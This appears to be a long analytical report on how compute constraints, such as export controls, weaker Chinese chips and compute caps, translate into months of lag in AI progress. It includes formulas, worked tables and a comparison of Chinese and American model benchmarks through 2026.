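Arithmetic speed matters more for processing a prompt than for generating text, because the chip can handle thousands of prompt tokens together and reads the parameters only once for all of them. An agent sends nearly the same text again at every step, so companies avoid much of this work by keeping the KV cache from a customer's previous request.

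Inference also needs far fewer chips to work together. Each copy of the model needs enough memory for its parameters and KV caches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at 8 bits each would fill 13 Ascend 910Cs or 20 H100s. Even with several times as many chips for the caches, the group is tiny compared with the 100,000 or more in a frontier training run. A chip failure interrupts only one group's requests.

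Distance barely slows inference, because only text has to travel. A round trip to a site 1,000 km away adds about 10 milliseconds, which a user waiting for a reasoning model won't notice. Operators do have to send each conversation back to the site that holds its KV cache or recompute the cache.

### Reinforcement learning at a distance

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to inference, and distant chips can do that part. Many groups of chips use the current model to generate attempts at tasks, while a central cluster adjusts the parameters and sends out the new version. Only the chips in the central cluster have to exchange data at every step, as chips do in pre-training.

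The attempts are easy to move. Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 400 megabytes of text, which a 10-gigabit business line carries in a third of a second. Sending out the parameters takes longer, about 21 minutes over the same line for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, before any compression. The distant groups can keep using the old version during the transfer, so some attempts come from a slightly outdated model. The delay matters less when a single attempt takes an hour than when it takes a few seconds.

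Weak chips are less of a disadvantage here too. Suppose a chip takes twice as long as an H100 to adjust parameters but generates text equally fast. If generation is four-fifths of the work on H100s, the whole job takes 1.2 times as long, whereas pre-training would take twice as long. Generation's share of the work varies with the task and the length of the attempts, and the central cluster still needs good links. The Shenzhen team post-trained V4-Pro within a single cluster, and according to a city government post that Feng quotes, post-training needs several times as much computation and communication as plain inference.

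Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, tried the scattered version in 2025 with INTELLECT-2. Contributors around the world generated attempts at problems, while a central group of chips trained the 32-billion-parameter model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's finished reasoning model, and scored only slightly higher than that model on most tests. The run showed that the arrangement works over the internet, but not that it can produce a large gain in capability. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single ordinary cluster.

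A large company with several data centres has a much easier task than a volunteer network, because it controls the machines and has fast links between them. Its best use of a distant site with spare chips is probably generating attempts.

How much this helps depends on how much reinforcement learning improves capability. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate relies largely on charts of o1's scores on AIME, a competition mathematics test, where 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80% and 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord argues that developers could make such large increases in reinforcement learning compute only because they started from a very low base, and that increases of this size will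 soon be impractical.

Epoch AI is sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, the charts have only a few points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one small-scale study, a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. But Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer that successfully scatters its training will still need more chips to generate those longer outputs.

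### Chinese chips in live service

Chinese chips were running trained models well before anyone used them for large training runs. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash, one of its smaller models, on Huawei's Ascend 950. DeepSeek said those chips already handled substantial live traffic.

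In figures DeepSeek published from two hours of operation, the average request contained about 98,000 input tokens. Half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and the rest of each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second, much faster than people read. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that 97.2% of the input tokens came from the cache. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request, which explains much of the short wait. At full load, each chip could process 26,000 new input tokens a second, or 930,000 counting cached ones. A service whose customers sent new documents every time would need far more chips, or its customers would have to wait longer.

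凤凰网 also puts revenue at about 118 yuan (roughly $17) per chip-hour at off-peak prices. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, the chip would pay for itself in about seven weeks. The revenue figure is probably for a chip running at full load, and it leaves out electricity, servers, staff and idle hours. Still, the margin is wide enough to suggest that serving a small model on Ascends is a viable business.

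The figures don't show how the Ascend compares with Nvidia's chips on the same traffic, or how many Ascends DeepSeek uses. V4.1 Flash is also easier to serve than V4-Pro. But the engineering seems to have improved a great deal. An earlier team had to patch source code to run finished models on Ascends, whereas developers can now start from code that DeepSeek uses every day. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) summarises brokers' research and reports that the software reaches 98.5% of the chip's peak speed on the attention calculation. Brokers who recommend chip shares have reason to choose the best number, and the speed of one well-tuned calculation is weak evidence of the whole model's speed.

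Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade between DeepSeek, which can't buy the compute it needs, and Huawei, which has no leading lab of its own to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They also find that many Ascend 950s fall short of the intended specification. Huawei sorts the processors and the memory by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Uneven chips would complicate a synchronous training run, but for inference an operator can send separate requests to each kind of chip.

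The brokers in 中财网's report expect that running inference on Ascends will free Nvidia chips for developing new models. For a lab with both kinds of chip, this is the most direct way inferior chips can speed up research.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

The same shift makes a chip shortage more damaging, because long reasoning and agents use many more tokens. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. Its examples rise faster than that, from millions of tokens for an hour-long task to billions for a week's work.

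A hypothetical lab has 100,000 H100-equivalents. Before its customers start using agents, 40,000 chips serve customers, 10,000 do final training runs and 50,000 run experiments. At 35% utilisation, the 10,000 training chips can complete one run of about 10^26 FLOP in a year. The lab then releases an agent. Customers use ten times as many tokens, while better software and smaller models cut the compute per token to a fifth, so serving customers now takes 80,000 chips.

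| Use | Before agents | Lab serves all the new demand | Lab limits customers and adds research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 40,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Final training runs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Experiments | 50,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Research agents | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |

If the lab serves everyone, its experiments shrink by four-fifths, even though its chips are no worse. A leader with a million H100-equivalents and the same customers would go from 960,000 chips for research to 920,000. Its advantage in research compute would grow from 16:1 to 46:1, with no change in either lab's total compute. Real leaders usually have more customers, which would narrow the difference somewhat.

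Suppose the lab limits its customers and gives 20,000 chips to research agents. GPT-5 does an hour of human work for $13, which buys 6.5 chip-hours at $2 each. At that rate, the 20,000 chips would do about 74,000 hours of work a day, as much as 9,200 engineers working eight-hour days. On the longer tasks, which cost $120 per hour of human work, they would match only 1,000 engineers. The chips could do more than these estimates because 2025 prices included the seller's profit, but the agents fail many tasks, and somebody has to check the rest.

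A lab with a weaker model gets less from the same chips. If it needs 32 times the inference compute to match the leader's model, the 9,200 engineers fall to about 290. Agents also propose experiments that need chips, and in the last column the lab has 20,000 fewer chips to run them on.

Chip quality matters most in the first column. If 40,000 of the lab's H100-equivalents are Ascends, it can serve all its customers on them and do its research on Nvidia chips, with little loss. Once customers need 80,000, the lab has to serve them on Nvidia chips as well, and it is limited by its total compute. RAND made the same point on a national scale in 2025, when it estimated that the US had about ten times China's compute and could therefore run about ten times as many AI workers, including AI researchers.

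A lab short of chips can raise its prices or turn customers away, as DeepSeek had to do with V4 Pro. It can also publish the model's weights so that other companies serve the model on their own chips. This leaves the lab more compute for research, but the lab gives up the revenue from customers those companies serve, and the country has no more chips than before.

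## Turning a compute shortfall into months of delay

Suppose the leader finishes a model today, and a follower knows the same methods but has a tenth of the compute. The follower can match that model once its own effective compute has grown tenfold. If the leader has r times as much compute, and the follower's effective compute grows g-fold a year, then

lag in years = ln r ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold, so g is about 14. The lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 14 = 0.87 years, a little over 10 months.

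A follower that has to find its own algorithms is further behind, because it also has fewer chips for experiments. If compute grows fourfold a year, a leader with ten times the follower's compute had the follower's current amount ln 10 ÷ ln 4 = 1.66 years ago, or about 20 months. If both labs turn compute into discoveries equally well, the follower has now made the discoveries the leader had made by then. Its algorithms are therefore also 20 months behind, and the 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency doesn't change the delay.

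Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls a version of this the replay identity in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In Gan's model, research speed depends on research compute and on the ability of the lab's own best model. Compute doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late has four times as much compute as the leader had at the same stage. It can then repeat the leader's path month for month, using an eighth of its compute for research where the leader used half. This works whatever the returns to extra research compute are, so the 20-month figure doesn't depend on them either. But it assumes that the two labs differ only in their chips. Today's follower can rent better coding agents and read more papers than the leader could 20 months ago, so 20 months is probably too long.

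Most followers get the leader's algorithms late. If they arrive d years late, the follower has to make up for the old algorithms as well as the missing chips:

lag = (ln r + d × ln 3.5) ÷ ln 14

For a tenfold compute shortfall, a six-month wait gives a lag of 13 months, a one-year wait gives 16 months, and a 20-month wait brings the lag back to 20 months.

The rule also puts the handicaps from earlier sections on one scale:

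| Shortfall in compute | r | Lag with the leader's algorithms | Lag with its own algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% lost by splitting training across sites | 1.05 | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Well-tuned Ascend 910Cs, one for each H100 | 1.5 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Badly tuned Ascend 910Cs, one for each H100 | 2.4 | 4 months | 8 months |
| A tenth of the leader's compute | 10 | 10 months | 20 months |
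| A twenty-fifth (Huawei's 2026 output against Nvidia's) | 25 | 15 months | 28 months |

The last column assumes that the loss affects experiments as much as training, which is wrong for split sites, since most experiments fit in one building. The rule also leaves out the months a follower would need to train its own version of a new model even if it had as many chips as the leader.

Because the rule uses logarithms, the lag grows more slowly than the shortfall. Going from a tenth of the leader's compute to a hundredth only doubles the lag.

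If both labs' compute grows at the same rate, the ratio r stays constant and the follower stays 10 months behind, even though the absolute gap in chips grows every year. If r grows, the lag lengthens. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, and both use the same algorithms. The follower's effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 12 months to match today's best model, but 16 months to match the best model of three years from now, when the leader will have 24 times the follower's compute.

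### How fast the inputs grow now

The rule's accuracy depends on its growth rates, and the rate for compute depends on what one counts. The compute used to train record-setting models has grown four- or fivefold a year, while labs' total compute has grown more slowly. Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's total compute at about 2.2-fold a year in 2025, and thought training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two because labs were giving them a larger share. The 2.2-fold estimate is based on dollar spending, and a dollar buys more FLOP each year, so the compute itself grew faster. According to ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, projects growth of about 2.8-fold a year.

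For a tenfold shortfall, and with efficiency still growing 3.5-fold a year, these rates give:

| Yearly growth of compute | Lag with the leader's algorithms | Lag with its own algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2.8-fold | 12 months | 27 months |
| 2.2-fold | 14 months | 35 months |

The compute growth rate hardly matters to a follower that can copy better algorithms, because those algorithms provide at least half of its progress. A follower that can't copy them needs ten times more compute than it has, so slower growth means a longer delay.

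Epoch AI expected growth in labs' compute to slow, because investors want to see returns from one generation of models before they pay for the next, and each generation takes longer to build. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The slowdown hasn't shown up in spending so far, as OpenAI's commitments for 2026 are about triple those for 2025. If it does come, the leader will meet the long waits first, and a follower with free access to chips could narrow the compute ratio, though export controls would make that harder.

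Training compute may already be growing more slowly at some labs. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of its frontier models that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less, including reinforcement learning, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The 10^26 figure is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks the statement allows that the largest Claude models used more. He also guesses that methods new in 2026 made each FLOP about three times as productive. Any lab with 100,000 H100s could do a 10^26 FLOP run in a month, so if Anthropic's figure is typical, its rivals lack its methods more than they lack chips for the final run.

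That fits with estimates that credit most progress to algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%. With compute growing fourfold a year, a 60% share means algorithmic efficiency grows eightfold a year, which cuts the copying follower's lag from 10 months to 8. If efficiency grew 60-fold a year, the rate MIRI found for followers catching up, the lag would be 5 months. But a reader of MIRI's analysis objected that the result rests mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency, so later models looked efficient next to them.

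Results are harder to interpret than inputs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The index has since risen steadily, by about 7.5 points every half-year. The best model scored 147.5 in June 2025, 155.1 in December 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. Another possible yardstick is pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve. The curve can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning.

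There are signs of a newer acceleration inside Anthropic. METR sent evaluators into the company and estimated that it was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because it could help competitors.

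Doubling the pace squares g, from 14 to 196. If both the leader and the follower speed up, the follower's lag halves to about 5 months, but it still has only a tenth of the compute and its models are no closer to the leader's in ability. If only the leader speeds up, the follower still matches today's best model 10 months late, but it matches the model the leader builds a year from now 22 months late. This could happen if the leader keeps its strongest research agents to itself.

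### When compute growth slows for everyone

Whitfill and colleagues took up a related problem in November 2025, namely how much later the leaders themselves would reach a given time horizon if their compute grew more slowly. They join their link between effective compute and time horizon to their equation for research:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how strongly experiment compute (E) speeds up research, and β measures how quickly algorithmic efficiency (A) gets harder to improve as it rises.

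This equation pulls A towards a steady rate of growth. If A grows too fast, A^β outruns E^λ and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, E^λ pulls ahead and progress picks up. The two balance when

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues think the balance returns within months after a change, because compute grows so fast. If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the result is

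growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute

With their estimates of 0.45 for γ, which links compute to time horizon, and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, the multiplier is about 0.9. That fits the history from 2018 to 2025 reasonably well, when OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

Compute growth is the only term on the right-hand side that changes over time, so halving it halves the growth of the time horizon and lengthens the doubling time from seven months to 14. Halving here means halving the logarithm, so fourfold growth a year becomes twofold. The effect is slightly smaller if researchers count as an input. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If labour supplies two-thirds of the input to research and keeps growing at that rate, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%.

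The model holds only if γ stays constant as compute rises. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If γ is constant, each family should fall on a straight line with the same slope. They fitted one slope to 30 points, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts.

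The points bent downwards at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same text regardless of size. The largest model was therefore big for the amount of text it was trained on, which wastes compute. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that should have given the same prediction error, and the R-squared rose to 0.949.

This is modest support. It comes from only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmark scores. They measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR normally does. They don't consider the evidence decisive, and a curve that flattens slightly fits even better, at 0.972.

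The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Compute then grows about as fast as before until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that can do one-month tasks at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033, four years later than on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

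Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. Suppose growth slows today and the doubling time goes from seven months to 14. A goal five doublings away then takes 70 months instead of 35, a delay of 35 months. A goal ten doublings away is delayed by 70 months. If γ falls as compute grows, the delays are much longer, and one-week tasks arrive seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

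The forecast could fail if any of several assumptions is wrong. The most important is that more labour, human or artificial, can't replace experiments. If AI researchers could improve algorithms with little extra compute, progress could keep accelerating while compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules this out. They also assume that the relation between compute and time horizon, measured up to 2025, holds over several more orders of magnitude. They treat progress as steady, although both of Epoch AI's acceleration dates fall within their data.

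### The forecast a year later

Time horizons have grown faster than Whitfill and colleagues forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At seven months per doubling, models would reach one-month tasks around spring 2028, perhaps a year earlier than on the simple trend Whitfill and colleagues drew and about five years earlier than in their main forecast.

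That doesn't refute their claim about compute. The slowdown they assumed doesn't start until about 2028, so they could be wrong about the starting pace and right about what happens when growth slows. The acceleration at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with their model. If most of a doubling in pace came from AI doing research, labour matters more than their model allows. But AI researchers run on chips, and a lab can't run more of them without taking compute from something else, so a lab short of compute would also be short of this kind of labour.

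The rest of the forecast will also be hard to check, because its main milestones lie ten times beyond the reliable range of METR's old tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November 2026 that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### A sudden tenfold cut

Labs can also lose compute they already have, or have to stop using it for research, as an arms-control agreement might require. A model's estimate of the delay then depends heavily on how it treats training the lab has already done.

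The usual method is to multiply total training compute by algorithmic efficiency. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) identifies it in two well-known models of AI progress, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. The method works for smooth growth, but both ways of applying it to a sudden cut give wrong results. Cutting the total tenfold makes the lab's capability collapse overnight, as if it had lost its best model. Cutting only what the lab adds to the total overstates its progress, which would slow by only about half, or less, because each new algorithm improves every FLOP the lab has ever spent, even those from years before the algorithm existed.

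A better approach is to let capability build up as training happens. Call the accumulated effective training Q and the FLOP spent on training each year T. Then

yearly increase in Q = T × A

pace of progress = T × A ÷ Q

A new algorithm now improves only the training that comes after it. When the lab loses nine-tenths of its chips, it keeps its best model, so Q doesn't fall. But T falls tenfold, so the pace does too. The pace then partly recovers because algorithms keep improving while Q barely grows, so each month of new training adds a larger percentage to Q. The recovery stops when Q grows as fast as A.

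The new pace depends on how the cut affects research. For a cut by a factor of r, the steps are:

1. Research effort falls by r^λ, because there are fewer chips for experiments.
2. The pace at any given level of capability is N times slower than it would have been. N is the slowdown.
3. T is r times smaller but the pace is only N times slower, so the lab must have reached that level with algorithms r ÷ N times as efficient.
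4. Better algorithms are harder to improve, which slows research by a further (r ÷ N)^β.

So N = r^λ × (r ÷ N)^β, and solving for N gives

N = r^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

Take a tenfold cut with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Research effort falls 3.2-fold. The lab ends up 5.6 times slower, with algorithms 1.8 times as efficient at each level, and 3.2 × 1.8 is 5.6. Other values give:

| Effect of compute on research (λ) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
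|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

If ideas never got harder to find, β would be zero and only the loss of experiments would matter. If they got harder to find extremely fast, better algorithms could not make up for any of the missing chips, and the slowdown would be the full factor of ten.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, modified to accumulate training in this way, gives a slowdown of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the present rate of algorithmic progress, and some from λ, which the group estimated by polling AI researchers. With the other inputs at their medians, the slowdown varies only from 5.2 to about 6 depending on how capable the models are when the cut comes. The interval may be too narrow, because in August 2026 even the most aggressive version of the group's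 forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred for November.

The true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than the model's estimate, because the model treats AI development as a single training run that never ends. Labs sometimes have to start again from random parameters to use a new design, and rebuilding Q from nothing delays a lab far more when it has a tenth of the chips.

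### Slowdown against lag

"Six times slower" compares two labs whose compute and staff both stay frozen, one at its old level and the other at a tenth of it. If the first lab would take one year to reach the next milestone, the second would take six and arrive five years late. If the first would take two years, the second would arrive ten years late. The delay grows for as long as the freeze lasts, so no fixed number of months can describe it.

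Under the lag rule, the same tenfold shortfall delays the lab by at most about 20 months, because its compute keeps growing. At fourfold yearly growth, the lab regains its original amount of compute after 20 months. The leader has ten times as much by then, but the lab advances at the same speed, 20 months behind.

The delay also depends on when the shortfall begins. In the AI Futures Project's model, if full automation of coding would otherwise arrive in 2030, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays it to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delays it by only about a year, because most of the growth has already happened.

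Chinese labs under export controls are closer to the lag rule than to the freeze because their compute keeps growing, while a cap on research compute is closer to the freeze. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit capabilities research to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in such research, so the cap is a 4.3-fold cut. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, that makes progress about three times slower. A year's delay would then mean that the progress made under the cap would have taken about six months without it, or somewhat longer if the company's total compute kept growing. The estimate is therefore in line with the formula if the explosion is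 near, as they believe.

### How strongly research depends on compute

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a square-root rule, under which quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. This is the λ of 0.5 in the worked example. The AI Futures Project's polling implies a similar value of about 0.4, at which a tenfold increase in compute makes research 2.5 times as productive. Whitfill and colleagues' figure for labour implies that compute makes up only a third of the input to research.

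These figures are closer together than the evidence warrants. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace compute. The same data supported opposite conclusions under two versions of their model. Labour and compute were substitutes in one version, but complements in the version that accounts for experiments having to grow along with frontier models. If they are complements, extra researchers are little use without extra chips.

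Research depends more on compute when AIs do it. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of experiment compute and with the fourth root of the number of researchers, since researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If the researchers are human, a fivefold cut in compute makes research 2.2 times slower. If they are AIs running on the same chips, there are also a fifth as many of them, and research is 3.3 times slower. For a tenfold cut with β = 1, the overall slowdown is 5.6 times with human researchers and 7.5 times with AIs.

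Gan's model also has a term for copying. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap with the leader every month:

follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

The follower starts six months behind, and diffusion provides 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, because diffusion contributes less as the gap closes and the follower has to rely more on its own research. A follower with the leader's compute would need 4.4 months.

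These numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan presents them as a scenario. They imply that the follower's own research is 7.6 times slower than the leader's. Under the square-root rule, compute alone could explain that only if the compute gap were about 58-fold, but ChinaTalk counts a seven- or eightfold gap between China and the rest of the world. Either the follower is much worse at research for other reasons or the scenario overstates how much diffusion helps the follower. Without diffusion, Gan's equation implies that the follower would take about 20 months to catch up with a leader that stood still.

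Copying the leader's algorithms may also help a follower less if its training runs are smaller. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25, so the saving grows about 1.3-fold with each tenfold increase in scale. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be 13 times behind in effective compute, even with the leader's exact recipe, and its lag would grow from 10 months to nearly 12. Davidson thinks such effects are small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

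For a tenfold shortfall, access to the leader's algorithms cuts the lag from 20 months to 10, while raising λ from 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't change it. If compute is frozen, the same increase in λ raises the slowdown from 4.5 to 7.1 when β is 1. Whether compute can still grow matters more than algorithm access or λ, because it determines whether the delay stops growing.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are even more sensitive to assumptions unrelated to chips. ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures Project's model so that one kind of AI research judgement, telling whether a gain on a test will carry over to real use, improves at a sixth of the original rate. Compute grows as before. The date at which AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every task moves from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month delay is as long as the whole lag of a follower with a tenth of the compute and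 no one to copy.

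## The measured lag of Chinese models, and how much of it hardware explains

By the lag rule, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should be 10 to 20 months behind. Several Chinese labs have about a tenth of their American rivals' compute or less, yet on most broad tests their models are only four to eight months behind.

### Lags on broad tests

Every model that has led Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 is American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Most of the recent scores could be off by two or three points in either direction. The leading score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so an error of three points changes the estimated lag by more than two months.

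The gap has not closed steadily. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, roughly estimates from Epoch AI's chart that Chinese models were about 26 points behind in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown to 9 points. A later comparison puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158, a five-point gap equal to about four months of progress at the recent pace.

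CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The American model with the closest score was GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that scored 749.

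Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in June. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post, uses the first test results for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, to estimate a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index. That score falls between those of two American models from earlier in the year, which puts the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing trend lines fitted to each country's best models gives a lag of about six months.

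### Estimates of a smaller gap

DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old.

Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released one week earlier, on 19. It beat Fable 5 on only 12. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked K3 third in the world. Using its index, scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or about three months behind by trend lines.

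Moonshot's next model made the gap look smaller still. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is K3 with further training, which raised its score on the Artificial Analysis index from 44 to 55. That put it fourth overall, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released the month before (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

| Chinese model | Basis | Lag |
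|---|---|---|
| All since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months (4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five domains | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own report | 3–6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all domains | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, hacking only | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |

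### Why the tests disagree

Some tests are too easy to show a gap. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. An average that weights such tests heavily makes good models look alike. On the harder PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

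Public tests may also overstate the ability of models whose developers trained on the questions or on close copies of them. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software bugs, but 16 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. These results are consistent with training on test questions but don't prove it, because PortBench's tasks are also harder and of a different kind.

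The choice of benchmark subjects matters at least as much. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks for K3, 24 tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found none on hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, so it reflects everyday usefulness fairly well but general ability poorly.

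K3.1 Pro shows the same split. In Moonshot's own comparison with the two leading American models, it scored 52% on a long coding test, against 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for GPT-6 Astra. On a scientific computing test it scored 38%, against 63% and 68%. Artificial Analysis found that its score on one set of command-line tasks rose from 13% to 67%, while its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose only from 47% to 52%. As Franzen observes, the extra training improved the model's ability to carry out tasks more than its general reasoning. That kind of improvement probably takes much less compute than a new pre-training run, so a lab short of chips would pursue it first.

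Analysts also measure the lag in two directions. The usual measure, the backward lag, is the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. The forward lag is the time until the follower matches the leader's best current model. The two are equal if both sides improve steadily at the same speed, but the forward lag is longer if the leader is pulling away. K3's backward lag was about five months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 expects Chinese models to match it around March 2027, a forward lag of 11 months with a range of nine to 14. The lag rule predicts the forward lag, so comparing its predictions with backward measurements makes Chinese labs look somewhat more efficient than they are.

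Even the backward lag changes from week to week, growing until a Chinese lab releases a stronger model and then dropping. Most of these numbers are measured on launch day, so they show the lag at a low point.

### Hacking and long tasks

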